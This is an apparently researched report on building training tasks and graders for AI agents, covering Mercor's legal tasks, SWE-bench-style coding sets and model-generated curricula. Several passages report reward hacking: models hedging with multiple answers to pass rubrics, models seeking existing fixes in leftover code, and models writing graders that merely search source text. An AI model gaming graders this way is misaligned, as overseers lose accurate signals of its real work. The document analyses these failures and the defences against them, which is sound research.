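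Foody used this environment as his example in the Sequoia Capital talk. A lawyer from a large firm wrote a scenario based on a real project. The lawyer also outlined the data room, the shared collection of documents for a case, listing its messages, emails, files and file sizes.

Next, someone has to create the documents. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of professionals who spent 5 to 10 days acting out each project. They took roles such as partner and associate, emailed each other, did research and wrote drafts, while one of them played the client. The average world contained 166 files. In Foody's account, models do much more of this work. The lawyer writes the outline and directs models that fill it in, much as programmers now direct coding agents. Mercor may have automated this step after building the test, or it may rely on models more for the data it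 sells than for the test. Writing the documents is probably the easiest part of the lawyer's job to hand over, because an invented email only has to be plausible and consistent with the other files.

Engineers supply the software, with little input from lawyers. Every world has the same nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a PDF reader, with 63 tools in total. A tool is a command, such as searching a PDF or reading one tab of a spreadsheet. The agent calls a tool, receives text back and decides what to do next.

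The lawyer then writes the prompt and the criteria. The Red Room task has three criteria. The answer must give the correct figure for each of the two companies ($56,709,300 for Star Tankers) and conclude that the figures are equal. While writing tasks, Mercor's experts tested their drafts on leading models such as GPT-5 and revised the drafts after seeing the answers. They also wrote a reference answer for every task. For 96 of the 480 tasks, an expert who had not worked on the task did it from scratch. About 10% of these tasks had a minor fault, usually in the prompt or rubric, and Mercor corrected similar faults in the rest of the set.

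The rubrics average about four criteria, compared with 167 for the Raytheon merger model. Because the lawyer asks for a number, the work is almost as easy to grade as one of R1's contest problems. The grading has similar weaknesses, since the criteria ignore the reasoning and rely on the lawyer's own answer. A lot of legal advice also can't be given as a number.

### Correcting the grader

Before Mercor delivers a task, the model that the customer wants to improve attempts it about ten times. A judging model scores the attempts, and AI checkers and people look for scores that don't match the quality of the work. If a good memo fails, the lawyer may need to reword a criterion.

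In the published test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the agent's work using the prompt, the agent's answer and any changes to the files. Its decisions matched the experts' on 98.5% of 747 criteria, compared with 88.2% for Handshake's grader. Short factual criteria are evidently much easier to apply than a banker's checklist.

Even so, Mercor discovered in July 2026 that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). The criteria checked whether the correct answer appeared, so a memo offering three different liability figures for Star Tankers could have passed if one of them was correct.

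Fixing this took more human work. Experts audited the tasks three times, and Mercor kept 240 of the 480. It added details to emails and other files so that each question had a single defensible answer. Its researchers also labeled 1,407 grading decisions by hand and used them to tune and test a new judge, which gives no credit for a hedged answer. The new judge also wrongly fails 8.0% of the criteria that an answer meets, up from 5.3%. The original judge was accurate when Mercor released it in January, but it needed repair by summer because the models had changed.

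### The GLM 4.7 run

Mercor had its partner Applied Compute train GLM 4.7, an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 355 billion weights. According to Foody, training on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing raised the model's pass rate on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. On the test's 160 law tasks, that is a rise from about 8 passes to about 43.

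The evidence for this comes from blog posts and a talk by the companies involved, and there is no technical paper. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report the same 26.6% in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* and put the number of tasks at almost 2,000. The starting score and the computing cost come only from the talk.

Mercor seems to have kept the training and test tasks apart. In *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) state that an earlier run on GLM 4.6 used 874 tasks from 50 worlds, and that none of those tasks or worlds appears in the test. The February post doesn't describe the split for the larger set, but Mercor gives the same assurance about the 1,928 tasks it used later in the year. However, Mercor wrote both the training and test sets in the same format, so a good score shows that the model can handle new cases of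 a familiar kind.

The before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because, according to a footnote to the February post, the original and trained models ran in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. The original model had the more elaborate harness. Foody and colleagues say that a more elaborate harness often helps, so the gain may be larger than it looks. But they don't report both models' scores in the same harness, and such details can matter. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), an independent study of tool interfaces, says its own APEX-Agents scores are not directly comparable with Mercor's because the settings and software versions differ.

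It's also unclear how much law the model learned. The original GLM 4.7 often failed to open the right documents, repeated broken commands and ran code in only 19% of attempts. The trained model ran code in 98% of attempts and needed 43 steps on average, down from 72. As with Handshake's small models, some of the gain probably came from learning to work in the environment.

An example from the earlier run suggests that the model also learned a more broadly useful habit of checking rules and figures before reaching a conclusion. The task was to decide whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, GLM 4.6 assumed that the payments were proportional to each shareholder's stake and approved them. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the arithmetic and found that one shareholder had been overpaid.

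Hedging may also explain part of the rise. The trained GLM 4.7's final answers were about three times as long as the original's, and Mercor scored them months before it began to penalize multiple answers. Foody and colleagues think the increase in length is too moderate to suggest that the model was adding information at random. They also point out that the original often replied only that it couldn't find the files, which makes the difference in length look bigger. That is plausible, but rescoring the answers with the new judge would be a better test.

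Mercor claims gains on other tests too. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, reports a rise from 55.0% to 62.7% on GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, and from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools. On Mercor's own APEX test, which supplies the right files and needs no tools, the score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%. The largest gain was in medicine, which the training tasks did not cover, while the score fell slightly in finance, which was covered. This fits the idea that the model learned general working habits, but Mercor sells the data it is evaluating, and the GDPval result comes from a single run.

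Mercor has since provided better evidence. Its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a similar training run using publicly available software. The score of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights rose from 16.11% to 27.29% across law, banking and consulting. Mercor released the code, the trained weights and records of the test attempts, so other people can check the scores, but repeating the training would require buying the tasks or writing new ones. Some support also comes from a customer, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its own legal tasks and says the model also did substantially better on Mercor's.

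GLM 4.7 had the best law score on Mercor's leaderboard in February 2026, at 26.6%. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 73.4% of the law tasks. Foody says that some leading developers buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much of the increase comes from similar purchased tasks and how much from a better model overall.

### Comparing the experts with the chips

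Foody didn't give a price for the 1,800 tasks, but elsewhere in the talk he said a customer might pay $2,000 for each legal task of this type. At that price, the set would cost $3.6 million, about seven times the $500,000 (roughly $278 per task) spent on computing. These figures leave out the cost of pretraining GLM 4.7 and the salaries of the people who ran the training.

The $2,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it, since Foody said that Mercor's tasks range from $50 to $10,000. It also matters how often a buyer uses each task. If a task costs $p$, a training run uses $c$ of computing on it, and the buyer trains on it in $r$ runs, then

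$$\frac{\text{spending on tasks}}{\text{spending on computing}}=\frac{p}{r\,c}.$$

The number of tasks cancels out. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a task with exclusive rights costs $2,000, a shared task might cost $400.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate a higher computing cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task per run, and expect a developer to use a task at least five times. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it has an interest in arguing that good tasks are worth the money.

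| Assumptions | Price of a task | Computing per task, all runs | Tasks ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive task, one run like GLM 4.7's | $2,000 | $278 | 7.2 |
| Exclusive task, five such runs | $2,000 | $1,389 | 1.4 |
| Shared task, one such run | $400 | $278 | 1.4 |
| Shared task, five such runs | $400 | $1,389 | 0.3 |
| Exclusive task, five runs at Erdil and colleagues' estimate | $2,000 | $2,400 | 0.8 |

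The first row is probably too high for Mercor's run. Mercor calls the tasks in its later run "off-the-shelf", meaning it sells the same ones to several customers, and the GLM 4.7 tasks were probably the same kind. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* lists 2,620 APEX-Agents tasks for license, 530 of them in law. Selling a task to several customers spreads its cost, though the lawyer does the same amount of work. In Foody's example, a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500. If ten customers buy the task, that cost comes to $150 per customer.

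This supports the view that expert tasks are an ordinary input, but tasks, unlike a written method such as DINO's, become less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's average score on the published law tasks is already above about 70%, the level at which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task. If the tasks for sale are about as hard, the newest models can learn little from many of them. Developers of weaker models can still use them, but the leading developers need lawyers to write harder ones. Foody thinks this is the part of the process that most needs people.

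### How realistic does the office have to be?

A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many companies have an AI quickly write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. A copy has to reproduce what happens after every click, even unusual ones, and its makers usually can't see the original code. Simple copies cost around $20,000, but a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

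Mercor had this problem with its own software. Its presentation tool returned an empty result even when a command had worked, its PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some programming packages were missing. Mercor fixed these faults and made the harness more forgiving, for example by letting a model retry a badly formed command. The average score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights then rose from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one pass through all the training tasks in the unrepaired version would have raised the score by about as much. A model trained in a faulty environment therefore learns partly how to get around the faults, which is no use in a real office. GLM 4.7 was trained months before these repairs, so it may have learned some of these workarounds too.

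Realism helps when it gives the model something worth learning. In the revised APEX-Agents, a client's preferred calculation method might appear only in an old email. A prompt that stated every preference would not teach a model to search for them. Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of its attempts, but it did much better in those attempts.

In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, another data company, make a broader claim for realism. They built a simulated customer-support business with over 2,500 records and 23 tools, and report that training GLM 4.6 there also improved its performance on outside tests. To show that realism was the reason, it would help to train the same model in a cruder version of the business and compare the results.

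Mercor tested its trained Qwen models outside the simulated office, giving them only ordinary commands for running code and handling files instead of the office applications. Most of the improvement remained. This suggests that the documents and questions matter more than the copied applications, at least for this test, where 422 of the original 480 tasks require only a written answer. The quality of the copy presumably matters a lot more for work that a person can do only inside a particular program, such as updating a customer database through its website.

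The agent also has no colleagues in the simulated firm. The inbox is full of messages, but nobody answers new ones, and the agent's instructions rule out asking for help or clarification. The 92 lawyers in Vidgen and colleagues' survey spent 23% of their time on communication and meetings. When Foody asks people what share of their tasks involves others, most say 60% or 70%, but he thinks only about 1% of AI tests measure work with others. Mercor plans to add virtual coworkers. A language model can play a client cheaply, but a lawyer would probably have to decide what the client knows, wants and will mention only if asked.

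Most of the tasks are also short. In the check of 96 tasks, experts needed an average of 1.37 hours, whereas a real lawsuit or merger goes on for months. Foody says that agents mostly aren't trained on work that takes more than ten hours, and he wants tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, having a lawyer complete a 100-hour task once would cost $15,000, before anyone wrote a rubric or checked it. Computing costs might rise as fast as the lawyers' fees, because the model's attempts would also be longer, but a developer could afford far fewer such tasks.

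## Software repositories turned into training tasks

Programmers have for years published material that can be turned into training tasks, whereas a lawyer has to invent a case file before a model can practice on it. On GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, users report faults in "issues". Someone proposes a fix in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Many fixes come with tests, short programs that check whether the code now works as it should. Researchers have turned these records into hundreds of thousands of tasks, some for a few cents each. The main weakness is the tests, which often reject correct work or accept incomplete work.

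### How a bug fix becomes a task

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. One user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. If a value was marked as a string in the code, the user wanted the diagram to show that. A contributor fixed this and added tests.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned 2,294 fixes like this one into tasks. The procedure was:

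1. Find a merged pull request that resolves an issue and also changes the project's tests.
2. Separate the tests from the fix.
3. Restore the code to its state before the pull request, add the new tests and run them.
4. Apply the fix and run the tests again. Keep the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it.
5. Give a model the text of the issue and the old code, but neither the fix nor the tests. When it has finished, run the tests on its version.

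Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and they check whether the model has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and they check whether the model has broken anything else. Without them, a model could pass by making pyreverse read type hints even if it ruined the diagrams of code that has none. A typical SWE-bench task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the model has to pass every test of both kinds.

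Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and turned about one in 39 into a task. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changed 33 lines. The best model they tested in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

### Less human work per task

Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible, for example because the issue was too vague. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a 2024 attempt to remove them. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which works out to about ten expert reviews per task kept. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), also checked by people, has 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages. Sets of this size are fine for testing but small for training.

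Getting old code to run is a large part of the work, because each project needs particular versions of other software. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each project's files, write installation instructions and correct them using the error messages. The method worked for at least one task in 31% of projects and produced 21,336 tasks, which nobody checked individually.

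*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made tasks from code changes that nobody had described in an issue. A model wrote the issue from the code change and the failing tests, and it also wrote tests where the project had none. People still helped work out how to install the projects. To test whether the model-written issues were good enough, Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 solutions to tasks with real issues and another on 400 solutions to tasks with model-written ones. The models solved 28.0% and 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively.

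For SWE-smith, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, started with working code and broke it. If a change makes an existing test fail, the original code is the solution and the test is the grader. One installation can serve hundreds of tasks, so a person needed only about eight minutes per project. The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time, or less than three cents and 1.5 seconds each. (The money covered written issues for only 10,000 of the bugs, but describing the rest would have added only about $1,000.)

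Yang and colleagues also compared ways of breaking code. They trained a small model on the same number of solutions to each kind of bug. Undoing a real past fix gave the highest score, 9.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Having a model rewrite a function from its description gave 8.8%, and mechanical changes, such as deleting a condition, gave 8.6%. The differences among these three are within the margin of error. Asking a model to insert a bug did worse, at 5.7%.

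The 2026 sets are mostly larger. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) went through 29.5 million pull requests and ended up with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. They also released over 120,000 tasks that they had checked less thoroughly. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a set called Scale-SWE, using one AI agent to install each project, another to write tests and a third to describe the problem. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set, which comes from Alibaba's Qwen team.

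In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi created tasks without using any record of past changes. They had an agent choose a working feature, delete it and describe what it should do. The agent then ran the original code to find out what results the tests should expect.

| Set | Method | Tasks | Projects | Stated cost | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Engineers checked existing tasks | 500 | 12 | Three reviews for each of 1,699 candidates | Built as a test |
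| SWE-rebench | Automated collection | 21,336 | 3,468 | None given | None reported |
| R2E-Gym | Past code changes, partly manual installation | 8,135 (4,578 used in training) | 10 in the training set | None given | 7.0% to 34.4% on Verified |
| SWE-smith | Inserted bugs | 50,137 | 128 | $1,360 and 20 hours of work | 6.8% to 40.2% on Verified |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Automated collection | 32,079 | 3,617 | About $1,900 for AI installation, plus 26,400 hours of computer jobs | No training run |
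| Scale-SWE | Agents wrote tests and descriptions | 100,000 | 5,200 | None given | 22% to 64% on Verified |
| SWE-Universe | Agents built environments and graders | 807,693 | Over 52,000 | None given | Final score of 75.3% on Verified, gain from these tasks unclear |
| CodeMidas | Agents removed working features | 5,545 | 3,185 | None given | 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, another test of software repair |

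The gains in the table don't show which set is best, because the researchers trained different models in different ways. For R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE, they trained a Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. Some of the gain therefore comes from the stronger model, and the tests mainly filtered out its failures. Ye and colleagues instead used RL on a model that was already fairly good, with 32 attempts per task.

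Installation is still an obstacle. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a system of several AI agents got an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects to run, compared with 23.5 for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. But developers can often overcome this with more computing. On 103 projects whose correct setup was already known, the best installation agent in the SWE-rebench V2 study succeeded 27% of the time on a single try and 63% within ten. Here, spending on computation fairly clearly replaces work that engineers used to do by hand.

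### A smaller set can train a better model

Ye and colleagues tested quantity and quality separately. Among carefully filtered tasks, 3,000 worked better than 1,000, and 5,545 worked better still. But the 3,000 filtered tasks worked better than about 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three tests in this comparison.

The team filtered the tasks in three ways. An agent searched each environment for traces of the solution. A second agent attempted the task four times, and a reviewing agent checked whether the tests had graded those attempts correctly. Finally, a leading model tried each task several times, and the team kept only tasks with both successes and failures. This last step selects for suitable difficulty as well as sound tests, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from removing faulty tasks.

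Some faults are easy to miss. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests. In the SWE-rebench V2 study, a model flagged tasks that seemed to have faulty tests or descriptions. GLM 4.7 solved 28% of the unflagged tasks on its first try but only 4% of the flagged ones, although the tasks were of similar size.

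Models are still mediocre at finding these faults. The original SWE-rebench team trained a model on the engineers' reviews from SWE-bench Verified to judge whether a task's tests were sound. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The Qwen team's later quality checker was right 79% of the time on a different set of human judgments.

### OpenAI's audits

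Even SWE-bench Verified had many faulty tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The share across all 500 tasks may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but it is probably well below 59%.

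The Pylint task is one of the faulty ones. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the contributor added in the fix but the issue never mentions. A model that fixes the diagrams with a differently named function therefore fails. The tests contain part of the contributor's solution, much as the criterion about clause 14 contained part of the lawyer's. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required unstated details like this. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task described only one of the three issues resolved by a pull request for SymPy, a mathematics package.

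OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

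The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorization may explain more. In its first audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

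### What faulty tests do to training

Both sets were built to test models, and people put a lot of work into them. Training sets that nobody checks by hand probably have at least as many faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains ambiguous descriptions and tests that don't match them.

The harm from a test that rejects correct solutions depends on the kind of training. If a model learns by imitating successful attempts, each wrong rejection only removes one example. RL also learns from failures, and the SWE-rebench team warns that flawed tasks can penalize an agent for correct work. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Pylint task. All eight fix the diagrams, but only one happens to name its function `get_annotation`, as the test requires. Under the GRPO formula, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes seven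 good solutions less likely and rewards the model for guessing or remembering the function's name.

If none of the eight attempts guesses the name, every advantage is zero and the developer has only wasted some computing. A nearly impossible task can therefore do more damage than an impossible one. Many developers drop tasks that no attempt solves, but this removes only the impossible ones, which is a good reason to review the tests themselves as well, as Ye and colleagues did.

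Some of these errors probably cancel out over thousands of tasks, since knowing the function name that one project expects doesn't help with the next. Errors that all push training in the same direction are worse. For example, if tests rarely check whether a fix handles unusual inputs, a model will learn that it can ignore such inputs.

Faulty tests also matter more as a model improves, because it learns to solve the sound tasks and the faulty ones make up a growing share of those it still fails. This is why OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks o3 struggled with, though those flawed tasks were only 16% of the whole set.

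### Reward hacking

Faulty graders also make reward hacking possible. A grader can only approximate what the developer wants. Tests approximate a working program, and a rubric approximates good medical advice. Where the approximation fails, a model can score well without doing the job. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, regardless of how the model did it.

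Training is very good at finding these gaps. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and a trick tried once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 50 times in a run of that length. The trick is also reinforced most strongly on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth succeeds by cheating, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65. Developers most want to train on hard tasks, so those tasks need especially good graders.

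A particular weakness of software tasks is that the solution already exists. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might search for it online or look at later versions of the code, which a copied project often includes. Removing the later versions may not be enough, because a compiled copy of the program or a temporary file can still contain the deleted code. Ye and colleagues removed such files, kept the tests out of the environment until grading, and then had an agent look for anything they had missed.

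Models that write graders also take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues asked agents to write scripts that would fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Some scripts only searched the program's source files for text from the fix, without running the program. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in about 7% of its attempts. A model in training could pass such a script by adding the expected text without fixing the program. The Qwen team therefore had another model read each script and reject any that didn't run the code.

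Each repair addresses only the tricks that people or their agents have found. The model in the next training run is often more capable and may find others. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Mercor's legal judge needed repair about six months after its release. A developer who buys a grader should therefore expect to pay for maintenance too, although AI agents can now do a growing part of it.

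### Why other professions lack such a record

Programmers describe problems to get them fixed, and they write tests so that later changes won't bring the problems back. Open-source projects publish both, so they produced training material as a by-product, as did people who captioned photographs on the web. By contrast, an accountant who corrects a colleague's tax return almost never writes a program to catch the same mistake next time.

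Complete records are uncommon even in software. Of the 29.5 million pull requests in the SWE-rebench V2 study, 8.6 million included tests, and only about 806,000 also had a linked issue. Models can fill many of these gaps by writing the issue, the tests or both, but they can do this reliably only because someone can run the code to check the result. There is no such test for whether a contract protects the client. Spreadsheets are closer to code in this respect, which is probably why *FinEvo* could make financial tasks by planting errors in existing workbooks, much as Yang and colleagues did with software.

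The public record also leaves out much of what software engineers do. Each SWE-rebench V2 task has to run in a single container (a self-contained package of software), so the set omits many systems that depend on several services or databases. Passing tests is also weak evidence of good design, since, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out, many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. Another interviewee said that customers increasingly want environments that resemble a real programmer's workplace, with a code editor and a system for tracking issues. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new coding tests specifically for AI models. Even in software, AI developers still pay people for the hardest material. Barber and Denain heard of especially complex programming tasks that cost $20,000 each, though such prices are rare.

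## Tasks and curricula generated by programs and models

The hardest programming tasks are expensive because an engineer has to think of something the best models can't yet do, build it and check it. If a program could do this, developers could get harder tasks by buying more computing power, much as AlphaZero got stronger opponents by playing more games. Researchers began working on this well before language models could write usable code. Current systems produce thousands of tasks, but many are broken and many others are too easy to teach a strong model anything.

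### Obstacle courses and mazes

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on environments that a model designs for itself, traces the idea back to POET, a 2019 project that trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. POET kept a set of courses, each paired with a walker learning to cross it. From time to time, it made a new course by slightly changing an existing one, for example by widening a gap. It dropped the new course if it was far too easy or far too hard for the walkers. Otherwise, it tested walkers from the other courses on the new one and paired it with the best. These transfers helped POET produce walkers that could cross courses too hard to learn from scratch.

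PAIRED (2020) replaced random changes with a designer that learns. The obvious reward for a designer is the agent's failure, but then it can simply build impossible mazes. PAIRED therefore trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards the designer for the difference between their scores, called regret:

$$\text{Regret}(e)=U_A(e)-U_P(e).$$

Here $U_A(e)$ is the antagonist's score in environment $e$ and $U_P(e)$ is the protagonist's. Suppose the designer can choose between three mazes:

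| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall around the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight corridor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A designer rewarded for the protagonist's failures would choose the first maze. With regret as its reward, it chooses the third, and the antagonist's success proves that this maze can be solved. Once the protagonist's score there rises to 0.7, the regret is only 0.1, so the designer has to find a new maze. The antagonist serves the same purpose as a paid reviewer who works through a task to make sure it's possible.

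DeepMind tried this kind of training on a much larger scale with XLand (2021), a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A goal might be to put a purple ball near a yellow pyramid. The final agents trained on 3.4 million different tasks, and the system favored tasks they could sometimes do. In 2023 DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, trained in a later version of XLand, could work out an unfamiliar game within a few minutes, about as fast as human players.

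DeepMind's engineers wrote rules for combining objects into goals, so nobody had to write XLand's 3.4 million tasks one by one. A program could grade every goal by checking where the objects were. XLand could produce endless new arrangements of balls and pyramids, but it couldn't produce tasks outside those rules, such as preparing a tax return.

### A language model writes the task

Language models can write programs, which can describe almost any setting. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, used this to create practice tasks for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Their pipeline has four stages:

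1. A program randomly picks a category, such as log analysis, a level of complexity and a scenario. A language model turns these into a request, along with private notes on the exact files and the expected result.
2. The model writes code that sets up a container with those files, and tests that check whether everything is in place. If the tests fail, it sees the errors and tries again, for up to three rounds.
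3. The model writes the grader, a second set of tests for the finished work. These must fail before anyone has done the task.
4. OpenAI's model o3 attempts the task 16 times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

The last stage removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. o3 solved roughly half of these on every attempt, so they would be useless for training o3, but they were hard enough for small models. After RL, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same pipeline.

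It improved much less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks made by people, where its score rose from 2.2% to 3.4%, or one more task. The best of the three trained models, which had first imitated 15,000 sessions by a stronger model, rose from 1.1% to 6.7%, or about five more tasks. Gandhi and colleagues say their generated tasks resemble programming contests more than the vague requests real users make.

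*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model than R1, describes a similar pipeline for a wider range of work. An agent receives a category, such as travel planning, collects data from the internet into a database, and writes tools for looking things up. It then writes a simple task and two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving program may use only the tools, which ensures that a model with the same tools can do the task. The agent then repeatedly makes the task harder, updating both programs each time.

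One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. A short program can check a plan almost instantly, though a model may have to search through many combinations to find a valid one.

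DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50, the model that had created the tasks succeeded on its first try 12% of the time, while GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time. RL on the generated tasks alone substantially improved an early version of V3.2 on three outside tests of tool use. A version trained with RL only on search and coding did not improve on those tests.

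Other pipelines invent the software as well. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI combined more than 3,000 real tools with over 20,000 invented ones, and had language models play the users and the tools. A judging model compared each session with a rubric, and K2 learned to imitate the successful sessions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a pipeline that needs only the name of a field, such as flight booking. The pipeline maps which tools produce information that other tools need, then creates each task as a path through that map, so a task can't require a tool that doesn't exist.

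### Most candidates are broken or too easy

Without checks, generated environments are unreliable. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of websites written by language models, an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Training on the unchecked websites worked poorly because flaws in the websites often caused the model to fail.

Even a task that works may have little value. *AutoGym* (2026), which describes another way to generate environments, reports that when a model writes tasks in a single pass, models of similar ability can often solve them. The tasks have complicated wording, but the paper calls their difficulty "largely cosmetic."

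Both problems show up in a large survey of public environments. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, describes collecting 47,678 terminal environments and keeping 127, about one in 375. Each one kept had a reference solution that passed its tests and met a list of quality criteria. Claude Opus 5 also had to fail at least half of its eight attempts and take at least 30 turns on average. The paper doesn't report how many environments were broken and how many were merely too easy, but the number of tasks in a public collection is a poor guide to how much a leading model could learn from it.

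Developers can afford to discard most candidates when each one is cheap. The four generation methods in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed, that is 34 to 43 cents per environment. If a developer kept only one in 375, each one kept would cost roughly $130 to $160, plus the cost of the attempts used to test all the candidates. That is still below the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for a typical task. The comparison is very rough because the environments in the two papers differ a lot.

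Pipelines can filter graders too. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), a model writes a checking program for a computer-use task, and the pipeline tests the program on six attempts. A language model judges the same attempts from the records, and an agent judges them by inspecting the files. The pipeline accepts the program only if all three verdicts agree on all six attempts. This probably catches many careless mistakes, though the judges may miss some of the same mistakes.

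### Making old tasks harder

Fan and colleagues started with 500 environments, made up of their original 127 and newly generated ones that passed the same filters. Agents then made each environment harder over 15 generations, changing it in one of three ways at a time. If the task was to repair a web server, for example, the agents could make it longer by adding a second fault that appears only after the first is fixed, change the scenario to a mail server with a similar fault, or change the skill so that the repair needs an unusual tool. Adding length worked best, lowering Claude Opus 5's pass rate by an average of 4.8 points per generation, compared with 2.9 for new scenarios and 2.7 for new skills.

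After each change, the reference solution had to pass, an empty solution had to fail, and a model checked the environment for other faults. During training, a scheduler gave the model being trained the easiest generation first and moved to the next when the model passed more than six of eight attempts. Without this schedule, the model would often have attempted tasks it couldn't solve at all, and GRPO provides no training signal from those.

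The team compared this method with two others, using the same number of environments and the same model, Claude Opus 5, to write them. One method merged several hard tasks into a single task. The other studied the failures of the model in training and wrote new tasks around them. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Training | Qwen, 27 billion weights | Qwen, 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
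| None (calculated from the reported gains) | 57.1 | 46.9 |
| Merged tasks | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| Tasks based on the model's failures | 62.9 | 55.1 |
| Tasks made harder over generations | 71.5 | 64.9 |

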